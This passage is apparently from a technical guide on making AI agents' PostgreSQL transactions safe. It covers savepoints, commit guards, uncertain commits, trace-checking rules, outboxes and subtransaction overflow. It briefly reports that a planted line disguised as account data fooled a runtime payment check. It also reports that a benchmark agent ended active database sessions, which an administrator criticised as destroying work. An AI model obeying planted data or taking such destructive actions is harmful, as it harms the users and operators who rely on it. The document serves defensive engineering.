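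A final-state score also doesn't show when an error entered the database or whether a savepoint was still open at that point. An agent gets a full score if it changed another customer's order and later repaired it, or if it left damage in a table without a checkpoint.

### When every check passes but the plan is wrong

An agent can pass every check and still produce the wrong result. For example, Lee asked for A and would take B only if A was unavailable. If the agent misreads this and starts with B, the row counts are still right, the lines still match the stock, and the order is still for 3 units. Each passed check may make the agent more confident and less willing to go back.

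In one of Chang and Geng's case studies, checking each step would have caught a failure too late. Friends had to collect a gift and some clothes before a wedding. In Claude 3.7's plan, the car picked up two passengers, drove to the gift shop and then went to the tailor. The plan had already failed when the car set off for the gift shop first, but a check on each stop would have passed until the car reached the tailor at 2:10, ten minutes after closing time.

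The best reply is to add checks that look ahead. Before the car leaves for the gift shop, the agent can test whether it can still reach the tailor by 2:00. Before the shop's agent adds a line for B, the harness can run a query that follows from Lee's request:

```sql
SELECT quantity < 3 AS may_offer_b FROM stock WHERE item = 'A';
```

The harness should also keep the savepoint before each important choice open after the checks pass, because a pass means only that the tested conditions hold, and the agent may still need to roll back. But if the agent and its checks rest on the same misunderstanding of the request, no query will reveal it, so Lee has to see the proposed order before the commit.

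## Committing the task and recording what took effect

Once Lee has approved the proposed order, the harness still has to commit it. PostgreSQL may answer COMMIT with a rollback and raise no error, or the connection may fail before any answer arrives, so the last step needs its own procedure:

```text
finish_task:
    wait for any running call, then accept no more
    if the transaction status is not T:
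        return "not committed", the original error
    if pg_current_xact_id() differs from the ID saved after BEGIN:
        return "the task's transaction has already ended"
```

    send SAVEPOINT before_commit
    lock the rows that the plan depends on
    run the end-of-task conditions
    send SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE
    if a condition failed or a statement raised an error:
        send ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT before_commit
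        send RELEASE SAVEPOINT before_commit
        return "not committed", what the checks found

    write "committing transaction 740" to a journal outside the database
    send COMMIT, alone in its message
    tag COMMIT:                      the work is saved
    tag ROLLBACK:                    nothing is saved
    error, connection still open:    nothing is saved
    no reply, or connection closed:  the outcome is unknown
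```

The status test comes first because every check would fail with 25P02 in the aborted state. If the checks succeed, the harness runs COMMIT without first rolling back to `before_commit`, since that would release the locks. The final checks should therefore only read data.

COMMIT can still fail, for example with a serialization failure at the strictest isolation level. The harness should wait until it has read the `COMMIT` tag before telling Lee that the order is placed.

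### Blocking a commit when the data has changed

Lee wanted B only if the shop couldn't supply 3 units of A. Suppose the agent read A's stock as 2, didn't lock the row, and then waited ten minutes for Lee's approval. A commit guard, a test run as the order is written to the database, should stop the order for B if a delivery has since raised A's stock to 12, because Lee would no longer want B. It should allow the order if another customer has bought one unit of A, because the remaining unit still isn't enough.

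Zheng and colleagues tested sixteen operations, such as promoting a validated copy of a dataset, to compare such guards on PostgreSQL. In their scripted tests, another session usually changed something between the agent's read and its write, but only some of these changes made the write unsafe.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Operations completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Block after any change in the database | 0% | 29.0% |
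| Block if the row's version number has changed | 0% | 38.1% |
| Test the condition that matters | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the row, then test the condition | 0% | 89.8% |

The two strict guards completed fewer operations because they also blocked harmless changes, and they fell further behind on a busy database. With sixteen other writers and a pause of 0.3 seconds before each write, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8 percent of attempts when 10 percent of changes were harmless, and 45.5 percent when 70 percent were harmless. An agent that waits minutes for approval gives other sessions far more time than this to change a row.

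The version guard was also unsafe when it used the version number in the model's request. It let through unsafe writes in 4.9 percent of decisions, because a model sometimes gave a wrong number that matched the version the row had since reached. It let through none when it used the number the runtime had recorded during the read. A harness should likewise keep its own copy of any value it will compare.

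For Lee's order, the guard is the earlier query on A's stock with a row lock added:

```sql
SELECT quantity < 3 AS may_offer_b
FROM stock WHERE item = 'A' FOR SHARE;
```

FOR SHARE stops other sessions from changing the row until the commit, which follows within milliseconds. At the read committed isolation level, the query also reads the latest committed stock.

The zeros in the table apply only to the conditions that the guards tested. Zheng and colleagues also developed both the guards and the program that judged them for the same set of tasks. In a further test, the system checked the agent's permission in a separate service before writing, and 9.1 percent of the writes were unsafe because someone had revoked the permission between the check and the write. If Lee can withdraw his approval, the harness should read the approval from a row that it locks together with the stock.

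### When the connection drops during COMMIT

If the connection fails before the harness sends COMMIT, the server rolls the transaction back. If it fails afterwards, the order may or may not exist. In the mailing-list thread *How to handle failed COMMIT*, a developer altered the server to exit after carrying out a COMMIT but before replying. The data was saved, but the client reported only that the server had closed the connection, just as it would if the server had crashed right before the commit.

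Sending the whole order again could give Lee six units of B, and reporting success could leave him with none. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on this kind of uncertainty, using simulated services for billing, e-mail and similar work. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in transit, the rate was 56 percent. In 90 percent of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

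Looking first fails in the delayed case because an empty result can mean that the operation failed, is still pending, or finished but isn't visible yet (*RetryBench*, 2026). Li proves that no retry policy based only on such readings can be safe without a limit on the delay. Suppose an agent always finishes within time $T$ when the original request is lost, so it must resend by $T$. If the original request instead takes effect long after $T$, the agent sees the same results up to $T$, so it still resends and the action happens twice.

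PostgreSQL avoids this problem because it can report what became of a particular transaction. The harness opens a new connection and asks about the ID it saved:

```sql
SELECT pg_xact_status('740'::xid8);
```

EnterpriseDB's *Traceable commit for PostgreSQL 10* (2017) explains the answers under the function's older name, `txid_status`:

| Answer | Meaning | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
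| `committed` | The order is saved | Report success and send nothing again |
| `aborted` | Nothing was saved | Start the task again |
| `in progress` | The old transaction is still open, perhaps because the server hasn't noticed the lost connection | Wait, or end the old session, then ask again |
| NULL | The transaction is so old that the server has discarded its status | Look for other evidence |

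The harness has to check the transaction's status again even after ending the old session, because the commit may have finished before the session ended. It also has to get the transaction ID before sending COMMIT, because it can't determine from the new connection which transaction belonged to the task.

A row written in the task's own transaction gives a second kind of evidence. The harness inserts it between BEGIN and the first savepoint, so that no partial rollback can remove it:

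```sql
-- finished_tasks has task_id as its primary key
INSERT INTO finished_tasks (task_id) VALUES ('task-31');
```

Every new attempt at the task begins with the same insert. If the old transaction is still open, PostgreSQL makes the insert wait. If the old transaction commits, the insert fails with a duplicate-key error, which shows that the order exists. If the old transaction rolls back, the insert succeeds and the new attempt can continue.

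The task ID serves as an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. When Li let every service accept such keys, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it for the retry. The harness should therefore create the task ID and reuse it, without involving the model.

### One status for every step

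Even after a successful commit, the trace of Lee's order is misleading:

```text
call 1    INSERT orders, for Lee           success, order_id 501
call 2    INSERT order_lines, 3 units of A success, line_id 9001
call 3    UPDATE stock of A                error 23514
undo_to(2)                                 success
call 4    INSERT order_lines, 3 units of B success, line_id 9002
call 5    UPDATE stock of B                success
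COMMIT                                     COMMIT
```

Anyone who lists the successful inserts will wrongly conclude that Lee ordered six units on two lines. Call 2 succeeded, and its log entry was correct when the harness wrote it, but the later rollback undid the insert.

The transaction-status function can't correct this, because all five calls share the top-level ID 740 and the answer for 740 is `committed`. The harness has to keep a status for each call and update it whenever the transaction changes:

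| Event | Call 1: order 501 | Call 2: line 9001 | Call 3: stock of A | Call 4: line 9002 | Call 5: stock of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 succeeds | uncommitted | | | | |
| Call 2 succeeds | uncommitted | uncommitted | | | |
| Call 3 fails | uncommitted | uncommitted | failed | | |
| `undo_to(2)` | uncommitted | undone | failed | | |
| Calls 4 and 5 succeed | uncommitted | undone | failed | uncommitted | uncommitted |
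| Harness is about to send COMMIT | unknown | undone | failed | unknown | unknown |
| Tag `COMMIT` arrives | committed | undone | failed | committed | committed |

"Uncommitted" means that the statement succeeded but its changes have not been committed. A partial rollback changes this status to "undone" for every successful call after the savepoint, and a full rollback changes it for every successful call in the task. A connection failure before the harness has sent COMMIT has the same effect as a full rollback.

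The harness records "unknown" statuses before it sends COMMIT, so the record is already correct if the harness crashes before learning the outcome. After a restart, it can look up transaction 740 and change each "unknown" to "committed" or "undone". Calls 2 and 3 keep their existing statuses because a commit can't restore work that the server has already discarded.

Each entry also needs the SQL, the returned values, the savepoint and the transaction ID. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) propose twelve fields for general agent traces, including the time, the state before and after the action, and the ID of any approval. They found no real timestamps or structured state in any of the three collections of recorded agent runs they examined, although a harness has this information when it makes a call.

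### Where to keep the record

A partial rollback removes log rows too, so a log table in the task's own transaction would keep only calls 1, 4 and 5 of Lee's order. It would accurately list what took effect but wouldn't show that the agent had tried A first. After a full rollback it would be empty, just when a developer most needs to know what went wrong.

A separate log keeps all five calls, but a crash can make it differ from the database. If the harness writes an entry before acting and then crashes, the log contains an action that never happened. If it writes the entry only afterwards, a crash can leave an action without an entry. EnterpriseDB's *Transaction traceability in PostgreSQL 10 with txid_status(...)* (2017) recommends writing one note before the program commits a transaction and a second after the commit succeeds. After a restart, the program looks for first notes that have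 no matching second note and checks the status of those transactions in PostgreSQL.

*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a separate, tree-shaped record in which each step is attached to the one before it. Going back moves a pointer to an earlier step and leaves the abandoned branch in place, so the lines for A and B would appear as two branches from order 501. If an operation raises an error, Pollard doesn't store it as completed. But if an outside action succeeds and Pollard can't save the result, it can't determine whether repeating the action would be safe.

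The best choice for a database agent is to record the status of every call in a separate log and write the `finished_tasks` row inside the transaction. If the log is incomplete, the row shows whether the task committed. The log can be a local file or a table that the harness writes to over a second connection. A file still works when the database is down, which is when a commit's outcome is most likely to be unknown.

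### Three rules for checking a trace

With these statuses in the log, a program can check whether the harness and the agent have treated the transaction correctly. Temporal logic is a compact notation for rules about the order of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a version for traces that end, in which every formula can become a small state machine that reads one event at a time. The rules below need three operators:

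- $G\,p$: $p$ holds at this event and every later one.
- $p\;U\;q$: $q$ happens now or later, and $p$ holds at every event until then.
- $O\,p$: $p$ holds now or held at some earlier event. This operator comes from a related logic for past events, which Kekatos and colleagues use.

**No statement after an error counts as effective before a rollback.**

$$G\bigl(\mathit{error}\rightarrow(\neg\mathit{effective}\;U\;\mathit{rollback})\lor G\,\neg\mathit{effective}\bigr)$$

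Here *error* means an error that the server raises inside the transaction, and *effective* means the harness has logged a statement as having changed the database. The second half of the formula covers a trace that ends without a rollback.

**No step is reported as done unless its transaction committed.** For every step $s$:

$$G\bigl(\mathit{reported}(s)\rightarrow O\,\mathit{committed}(s)\bigr)$$

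**No e-mail or payment is sent before the commit.** For every outside action $e$ that depends on transaction $t$:

$$G\bigl(\mathit{sent}(e,t)\rightarrow O\,\mathit{commit}(t)\bigr)$$

Each rule accepts one of these short traces and rejects the other:

| Rule | Good trace | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | call 3 fails → rollback → call 4 effective | call 3 fails → call 4 effective → rollback |
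| Reports | calls 1, 4 and 5 committed → call 4 reported | calls 1, 4 and 5 committed → call 2 reported |
| Outside actions | transaction 740 commits → e-mail for 740 sent | e-mail for 740 sent → transaction 740 commits |

The bad trace for errors arises when a harness overlooks a 25P02 error and logs the line for B as saved. The bad trace for reports does contain a commit, so a looser rule requiring only some earlier commit would accept it. The rule has to name the step because call 2 was undone before its transaction committed. In the bad trace for outside actions, the commit succeeds, but the e-mail would have been false if it had failed.

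A harness can enforce all three rules as it runs, because a violation is visible as soon as the forbidden event is proposed. A rule such as "every committed order is eventually reported to the customer" can't be enforced this way, because it can't fail until the trace has ended. The system in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) likewise checks each proposed call against the trace so far and leaves "eventually" rules for the end.

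They also tested ways to respond to a violation. Five of seven models followed the prescribed procedures better when the call was blocked with a warning but the model could still insist on it. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings for four of the models, since they lost the chance to recover. A database harness shouldn't let a model insist on sending a premature e-mail, but it should explain the refusal and let the task continue.

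Such rules depend on a complete trace. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs against rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 percent of 123 harmless runs. The traces contained no approvals, so the rules in effect flagged every action of a risky type. Similarly, if a log had no commit events, the rule on outside actions would reject every e-mail.

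The events must also come from a trustworthy source. In another test, Kekatos and colleagues allowed payments only to payees that had already appeared in account data. A single planted line, formatted like account data, made the check accept 94 percent of the payments it had flagged. The researchers closed this gap by accepting only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made. For a database task, the harness should record a transaction as *committed* based on the server's command tag, never on text that the model or a customer wrote.

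### Holding back e-mails and payments

Detecting an early e-mail in the trace doesn't bring it back. *Cordon*, published in June 2026, describes a system that delays such actions until the whole task has passed its checks. Its condition for a commit is

$$\mathrm{commit}(T)\Rightarrow\mathrm{valid}(T,C_t)\land\mathrm{staged}(E)\land\mathrm{recoverable}(W,D).$$

$T$ is the task, and $C_t$ combines what the user wants, what the agent may do and what the system's policy allows at time $t$. $E$ is the set of outside effects, and $W$ and $D$ are the local writes and deletions. A task may commit only if it is valid under the present constraints, its outside effects are still waiting, and its local changes can still be undone. For Lee's order, the open transaction allows the local changes to be undone. The constraints depend on $t$ because Lee may cancel while the order is waiting.

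Cordon keeps the waiting effects in an outbox. A shop can build one as an ordinary table, and the agent's e-mail tool then adds a row instead of sending anything:

```sql
INSERT INTO outbox (message_key, recipient, body)
VALUES ('task-31-confirmation', 'lee@example.com',
        'Order 501: 3 units of B');
```

A separate program reads the table over its own connection and sends the messages. It can't read the row before the commit, so it can't send the e-mail early, whatever the model does. Rolling back to an earlier savepoint removes the message along with the order line it describes.

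If the sending program crashes after sending a message but before marking the row as sent, it has no record of whether the message was sent. Cordon stores an idempotency key with each effect and resends an effect only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it leaves the case for review. If the mail or payment service accepts idempotency keys, the program can safely send the request again with the same key.

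An outbox doesn't work when the agent needs the result of the outside action, such as whether a card payment went through. In that case, the shop can commit the order as "awaiting payment", charge the card, and record the result in a second transaction. If the charge fails, a compensating transaction cancels the order and returns the stock.

In Cordon's tests, an agent without protection committed a forbidden effect in all 45 risky tasks, such as leaking a secret through a summary or deleting too many files. Rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's developers built these tasks around the kinds of risk it checks for, so the perfect score doesn't indicate how well it would do on other tasks. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, Cordon made no clear difference to the success rate. When a person approved every risky task, the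 average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

Neither Cordon nor an outbox table can hold back an effect from a tool that bypasses it. For example, an agent that also has a shell with network access can send the e-mail directly, so the harness has to block that route.

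## What long transactions and many savepoints cost, and when to use something else

Delaying an e-mail until the commit has little effect on the shop, but delaying the commit can cause problems for everyone else who uses the database. Some of these problems come from how long the transaction stays open and would be the same without savepoints. Separately, having many subtransactions can slow down even connections that never touch the same tables.

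A longer task shows both. An agent enters a delivery of 70 items into the shop's database from the supplier's paperwork. For each item, the model takes 10 seconds to read the entry and write an UPDATE, which PostgreSQL runs in about 5 milliseconds. These times are illustrative. The total has to match the supplier's invoice, so the shop wants all 70 updates or none. The harness therefore runs them in one transaction, with a savepoint before each.

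### A transaction left open while the model thinks

The transaction lasts 700 seconds, almost 12 minutes, and the database works for only 0.35 seconds of that time.

PostgreSQL holds the lock on the first item's row for 690 seconds, and the average lock lasts 345 seconds. Customers can still read the stock, but anyone trying to buy a locked item has to wait. If somebody tries to buy the first item every 20 seconds, 34 people are waiting by the end. Releasing the savepoints doesn't shorten the wait, because a release gives up only the lock on the subtransaction's own identifier and passes all other locks to the parent, according to a comment in PostgreSQL's source file *xact.c*.

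The transaction also keeps a weak lock on every table it has used, even one it has only read. This lock allows ordinary reads and writes but conflicts with most changes to the table's structure. New requests queue behind a waiting change, so one open transaction can stop the whole shop:

| Time | Who | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | Agent | UPDATE stock, first item | Succeeds, transaction stays open |
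| 1:00 | Developer | ALTER TABLE stock ADD COLUMN ... | Waits for the agent |
| 1:01 | Customers | SELECT quantity FROM stock ... | Wait behind the ALTER TABLE |
| 11:40 | Agent | COMMIT | Everyone continues |

The developer can set a short `lock_timeout` before the ALTER TABLE, so that the statement fails after a brief wait for its lock instead of continuing to block the queries queued behind it.

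*DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents must find and repair faults in live databases, includes a blockage of this kind. In one PostgreSQL case, an uncommitted transaction blocked a schema change, and later readers queued behind it. Four clients also kept running bulk updates while eight others ran heavy queries under restrictive server settings, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from the open transaction.

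An agent using GPT-6 Astra worked on this case for ten rounds. It inspected the locks, ended sessions and refreshed the database's statistics, which improved performance only modestly. It spent four rounds on individual sessions without stopping the programs that kept submitting the updates. A human database administrator criticised it for ending active sessions, which can destroy work in progress, and recommended coordinating with the transactions' owners instead.

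Such a repair could easily undo the work of the shop's agent. If an administrator, human or AI, clears the queue by ending the oldest session, and that session is the agent's, PostgreSQL discards every update in the delivery along with all the savepoints.

**Old row versions.** An UPDATE in PostgreSQL writes a new version of the row and leaves the old one for a later cleanup, called vacuum. Vacuum can't remove a version that an open transaction might still need. If the shop's other programs update 100 rows a second, about 70,000 obsolete versions build up during the delivery. Queries have to skip them, and the tables may stay larger afterwards.

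With a `transaction_timeout` of five minutes, PostgreSQL would end the session at around item 30 and discard all the work. An `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` of 30 seconds would allow for the model's pauses but end the session if a person took a minute to approve a step. Both limits are off by default. Leaving them off for an agent is risky, because a stuck agent could block customers for hours. The shop should decide how long it is willing to keep a customer waiting, then set the limits and design the task to fit.

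### What happens at the 65th subtransaction

Before PostgreSQL runs a query, it takes a snapshot, a record of which transactions are still running. It then compares the transaction identifier stored in each row version with the snapshot to decide whether the query can see that version.

To make this fast, each connection publishes its top-level transaction identifier and up to 64 subtransaction identifiers in shared memory. If there is a 65th, PostgreSQL marks the connection's list as overflowed, and every snapshot that any connection takes is incomplete until the overflowed transaction ends.

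If a snapshot is complete, an identifier that isn't on its list belongs to a finished transaction, but if it is incomplete, the identifier might belong to a subtransaction that didn't fit. PostgreSQL then has to look up the identifier's parent in `pg_subtrans`, which records the subtransaction tree, and follow the parents to the top. Nidzwetzki and Berube point out in *The dangers of Postgres subtransactions* that this affects queries on other tables and even in other databases on the same server.

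PostgreSQL needs these lookups only for identifiers in the snapshot's range, which starts at the oldest running transaction, so a long transaction makes an overflow worse. The delivery reaches its 65th update after 650 seconds. If the shop's other programs start 1,000 writing transactions a second, the range will contain about 650,000 identifiers by then.

#### Does releasing a savepoint free a place?

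According to PostgreSQL's manual, the 64 places hold "open" subtransactions, meaning those "not rolled back or released", which suggests that releasing a savepoint frees its place. But according to a comment in the source code, the places hold all subtransactions that haven't aborted, including released ones.

Rolling back to a savepoint frees places in the list of identifiers, but releasing a savepoint does not. The function that removes identifiers from the list "is only used to abort subtransactions", according to a comment in PostgreSQL's *procarray.c*.

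Green explains in *Fix pg_xact corruption from subtransaction abort after subcommit* that when PostgreSQL releases a subtransaction, it adds the subtransaction's identifier to the parent's list of committed children. Green was reporting a bug in which the identifier can stay on that list if PostgreSQL has to abort the subtransaction partway through its release, corrupting the record of which transactions committed.

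For the delivery, the number of identifiers depends on how the harness groups the updates:

| Arrangement of the 70 updates | Identifiers used | Overflow begins at |
|---|---|---|
| A savepoint before each, all kept | 70 | Update 65 |
| A savepoint before each, released after success | 70 | Update 65 |
| The same, with each update in a function that has an exception handler | 140 | Update 33 |
| Seven subgoal savepoints, with a released savepoint per update inside them | 77 | Update 59 |
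| One savepoint before every ten updates and none inside | 7 | Never |
| Two transactions of 35 updates | 35 in each | Never |

Using only seven savepoints avoids the overflow, but one misspelt name can then undo up to nine good updates. Failed updates don't count towards the limit, because the wrapper rolls them back. Rolling back after an overflow doesn't help, because the transaction stays marked as overflowed until the whole transaction ends.

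Releasing savepoints does help with calls that only read, because the first write also uses up an identifier for every open savepoint around it. Samokhvalov demonstrates this in *PostgreSQL subtransactions considered harmful* with a savepoint that used up an identifier although the program wrote nothing directly under it. If an agent explores the schema with 64 queries, keeps every savepoint and then makes its first change, PostgreSQL has to assign 65 identifiers at once, and the list overflows. A harness should therefore release the savepoint after every read-only call. A SELECT with FOR UPDATE counts as a write here, because PostgreSQL marks the locked rows with the transaction's identifier.

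A single tool call can also cause an overflow. Albe (2020), in *Subtransactions in PL/pgSQL*, warns about functions that contain exception handlers and run once for each row of a query, perhaps in a trigger. If the model updates 1,000 rows and the handler protects a write each time, the call creates 1,000 subtransactions, even though the harness set only one savepoint.

Since version 16, PostgreSQL has had a function that reports the count for each connection:

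```sql
SELECT pg_stat_get_backend_pid(b.n) AS pid,
       x.subxact_overflowed AS overflowed,
       x.subxact_count AS identifiers
FROM pg_stat_get_backend_idset() AS b(n),
     pg_stat_get_backend_subxact(b.n) AS x
WHERE x.subxact_overflowed OR x.subxact_count > 50;
```

The harness should run this over a second connection, because PostgreSQL can reuse an earlier answer within the same transaction.

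### How much slower the database becomes

Three tests measured the effect in different situations:

| Test | PostgreSQL version | Situation | Transactions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albe | 12 | Six clients each use 60 savepoints per transaction, then 90 | 167, then 69 |
| Nidzwetzki and Berube | 18.4 | Sixteen clients use no savepoints, and one other transaction overflows | About 7,200, then 160 |
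| Samokhvalov | 14 beta | Clients read from a replica while the main server has a long transaction | About 210,000, then 20,000 |

Albe describes his result as a 60 percent regression, but each transaction with 90 savepoints does 50 percent more work than one with 60. Adjusted for that, throughput fell by about 38 percent.

Nidzwetzki and Berube's test is closer to the shop's situation, because one transaction slows other people's work. Throughput fell from about 7,300 transactions per second to 900 within 15 seconds and kept falling as the range of identifiers grew. Throughput recovered within about ten seconds after the transaction ended. Their workload searched a growing table without a suitable index, so each query had to check many rows. A shop whose queries use indexes would probably lose less throughput. In the delivery, the overflow would last for the final 50 seconds, or for 370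 seconds if each update ran in a function with an exception handler.

Samokhvalov also tested releasing savepoints as the program went, and found no slowdown with 100 subtransactions per transaction. This seems to contradict the source code, but the length of the parent chain may explain it. If the program keeps every savepoint, each subtransaction is the child of the previous one, and finding the top-level transaction can take dozens of lookups. Releasing each savepoint before setting the next makes every subtransaction a direct child of the top-level transaction, so one lookup is enough.

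A shorter chain would help in a test like Albe's, which Samokhvalov's team reproduced, because the clients there read rows that other clients' subtransactions had written. It would help much less in Nidzwetzki and Berube's test, where the rows came from ordinary transactions and needed a lookup anyway. Releasing savepoints can therefore reduce an overflow's effect on performance, but it isn't reliable protection.

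#### Problems in production

A replica is a copy of the database server that answers read-only queries. In Samokhvalov's replica test, each transaction on the main server set only three savepoints, far below the limit. A separate transaction only obtained an identifier and stayed open for five minutes. The replica's throughput began to fall after about 18 seconds and recovered when the long transaction ended. An agent that sets no savepoints could cause the same slowdown if its transaction stays open while the shop's other software sets them, as many web frameworks do automatically.

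GitLab, a code-hosting service, had this problem in production. Its engineers described their response in a 2021 article, "Why we spent the last month eliminating PostgreSQL subtransactions".

According to Nidzwetzki and Berube, a replica that starts during an overflow may also reject every query until the overflowed transaction ends, because it doesn't have a complete list of the running transactions. If an operator adds replicas because the database is slow, they could be useless for as long as the agent keeps working.

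Samokhvalov also describes an incident that Nelson Elhage investigated, in which queries almost stopped under load. The program locked a row with SELECT FOR UPDATE, set a savepoint and then updated the same row. PostgreSQL treats the transaction and its subtransaction as separate holders of the row and records them in a shared structure. That structure becomes a bottleneck when many sessions do this at once. The problem disappeared when the team turned off the savepoints.

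The check that compares order lines with stock follows the same pattern if it locks the stock rows before the first savepoint. One agent is unlikely to cause problems this way, but a shop that runs many agents on the same rows should test the check under load.

#### What newer versions changed

In Samokhvalov's test, PostgreSQL had a fixed 32 pages of memory for `pg_subtrans`, enough for 65,536 identifiers. At 1,000 writing transactions a second, that covers about 65 seconds. In version 17 and later, administrators can set the size with `subtransaction_buffers`. By default, PostgreSQL chooses a size of up to 8 megabytes, enough for about two million identifiers, which would easily cover the delivery. These versions also divide the memory into banks with separate locks, so sessions wait for each other less often.

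These changes speed up lookups, but the limit of 64 remains, even in the current development source. Nidzwetzki and Berube measured their 45-fold drop on version 18.4, which already had the larger memory and the separate locks. They found that queries spent a significant part of their time waiting for a lock on `pg_subtrans`. For more than a decade, developers have discussed a different kind of snapshot that wouldn't need lists of identifiers, but the project hasn't adopted one.

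### Database branches

When an agent rolls back to a savepoint, it loses the changes it made after that point. A database branch is a separate, writable version of the whole database that shares unchanged data with the original. An agent can keep several branches, switch between them and compare the results.

Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, tested how well current systems support this way of working. An agent in their benchmark repeatedly creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to judge the result and sometimes deletes it. They simulated five kinds of task on a sales database and gave each system two hours per task:

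| Task | Steps | Branches deleted after use | PostgreSQL transactions | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 10% | Unable to run it | 25 steps | Finished |
| Finding the transaction that caused a failure | 10 | All | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Data cleaning | 200 | None | Unable to run it | 26 steps | Finished |
| Tree search over possible plans | 1,000 | 10% | Unable to run it | 33 steps | 170 steps |
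| Simulation of random outcomes | 1,000 | All | Finished | 348 steps | Unfinished, count unknown |

Creating a branch was fastest with transactions and savepoints, and the time didn't rise with the number of concurrent branches. But they could run only the two tasks in which the agent deletes each branch right after judging it. In the other three, the agent has to leave a state and return to it later, which savepoints don't allow.

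PostgreSQL 18 can also clone a database quickly on suitable file systems. Cloning finished the same two tasks as transactions, but it is awkward on a live system because no one can be connected to the original database while it is being copied. Of two other commercial services, TigerData finished only the search for a faulty transaction, and Xata finished none of the tasks, partly because the company switched off the researchers' access during the tests.

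#### Neon and Dolt

Neon is a PostgreSQL service that starts a separate computing instance for each branch. Dolt stores the database in a tree similar to that of Git, the version-control program, so a new branch is little more than a pointer. Ang and colleagues used Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version.

The two designs have opposite strengths. Neon took about 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads, especially of row ranges, were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. Neon's total read capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of branches, but the service allowed only 20 active branches at a time, which is why so many of its steps failed. Dolt's capacity stopped growing at four branches because all its branches shared one server.

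Some of the difference comes from the test setup. Dolt ran on the researchers' own server and Neon in its maker's cloud, so every Neon query crossed a network, which helps explain why Dolt read single rows faster. In the software task, Neon used 4 gigabytes of extra storage and Dolt 93 megabytes, although Neon had finished only a quarter of the steps. Ang and colleagues caution that Neon's storage reports are reliable only as rough magnitudes.

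The benchmark also doesn't measure how long other customers wait for a transaction's locks or how an overflow affects their queries. Its low times for savepoints are therefore no evidence that a long transaction has little effect on performance in a busy shop.

#### Can a transaction undo an index?

Ang and colleagues argue that transactions don't explicitly treat physical changes, such as new indexes, as something an agent can try out. Their feature table marks transactions and savepoints as lacking support for such changes. For PostgreSQL, this is too strong:

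```sql
BEGIN;
SAVEPOINT try_index;
CREATE INDEX lines_by_item ON order_lines (item);
EXPLAIN ANALYZE SELECT * FROM order_lines WHERE item = 'B';
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT try_index;   -- the index is gone
```

The same works for a materialized view, a stored query result. But CREATE INDEX blocks writes to the table until the rollback or commit, and the version that avoids this, CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, can't run inside a transaction. Neither can VACUUM or ALTER SYSTEM, which changes the server's configuration file.

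A narrower form of the argument is correct. An agent working in one transaction has to test two sets of indexes one after the other, while branches let it keep both and run the same workload on each.

#### What branches leave to the harness

Agents seem to need more ways to go back than people do. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, report that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as humans. They give no counts and don't say whether the comparison is per user or per task. The figures are a sign of demand, but they don't show that branches make agents more successful.

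A branch solves the delivery's locking problem, because the agent can work for 700 seconds without locking a row in the production database. But customers keep buying in the meantime, and their purchases don't appear in the branch. Replacing the production stock figures with the branch's would erase the effect of those sales on stock. Dolt can merge branches and report conflicts, but Neon has no merge feature, according to the benchmark's comparison. Without one, the harness would have to run the tested updates again on the production database, so the branch is mainly useful for testing them.

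The agent's other state, such as its files and running programs, also has to match the database branch. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python program that has stored details of a database's tables. If the agent switches only the database to another branch, the program keeps using the old details. The paper's prototype therefore saves files and running programs too. Saving the file system took 66 milliseconds, regardless of its size, while a container-based method took 11.21 seconds for 2 gigabytes.

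### Choosing a method

For the delivery, the best method is to **plan first and write in one short transaction**. The model spends its 700 seconds drafting the updates with no transaction open, and the harness then runs all 70 in about 0.35 seconds. If one fails, the harness rolls everything back, the model corrects that statement, and the harness runs the list again. Savepoints are still useful here because they let the harness continue after an error and report every faulty statement in one pass. Even if the list of identifiers overflowed, the overflow would last only about 30 milliseconds.

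This method also suits tasks that need a person's approval, since nobody waits for a lock while the person decides. But the data may change between planning and writing, so before it commits, the transaction has to check the conditions the plan depends on.

Planning first is harder when a later step depends on the result of an earlier write, such as a value that a trigger calculates. The harness can then rehearse the task by opening a transaction at each step, running all the statements so far, returning the new result to the model and rolling back. For 70 steps, it runs 2,485 statements, which take about 12 seconds of database work, and no lock lasts longer than 0.35 seconds. The rehearsals use up sequence numbers and leave obsolete row versions behind, and their results can change when other people change the data.

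**Short committed stages** also limit the waiting. If the agent commits after every ten items, no lock lasts longer than 90 seconds and no transaction comes near 64 subtransactions. However, customers can buy the new stock as soon as each stage commits. If the total then doesn't match the invoice, a compensating transaction has to subtract the quantities again, which will fail for any item the shop has already sold. Stages work best if each one is correct by itself, or if other programs ignore its rows until the agent marks them as final.

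**Savepoints in one open transaction** are the right choice when the agent must see the effects of its uncommitted changes before deciding what to do next. The task should also be short or involve only rows that nobody else needs. Lee's order takes only a handful of calls, so it fits if the shop can accept a lock on one item for up to a minute.

| Method | Use it when | In the 70-item delivery | Main risk |
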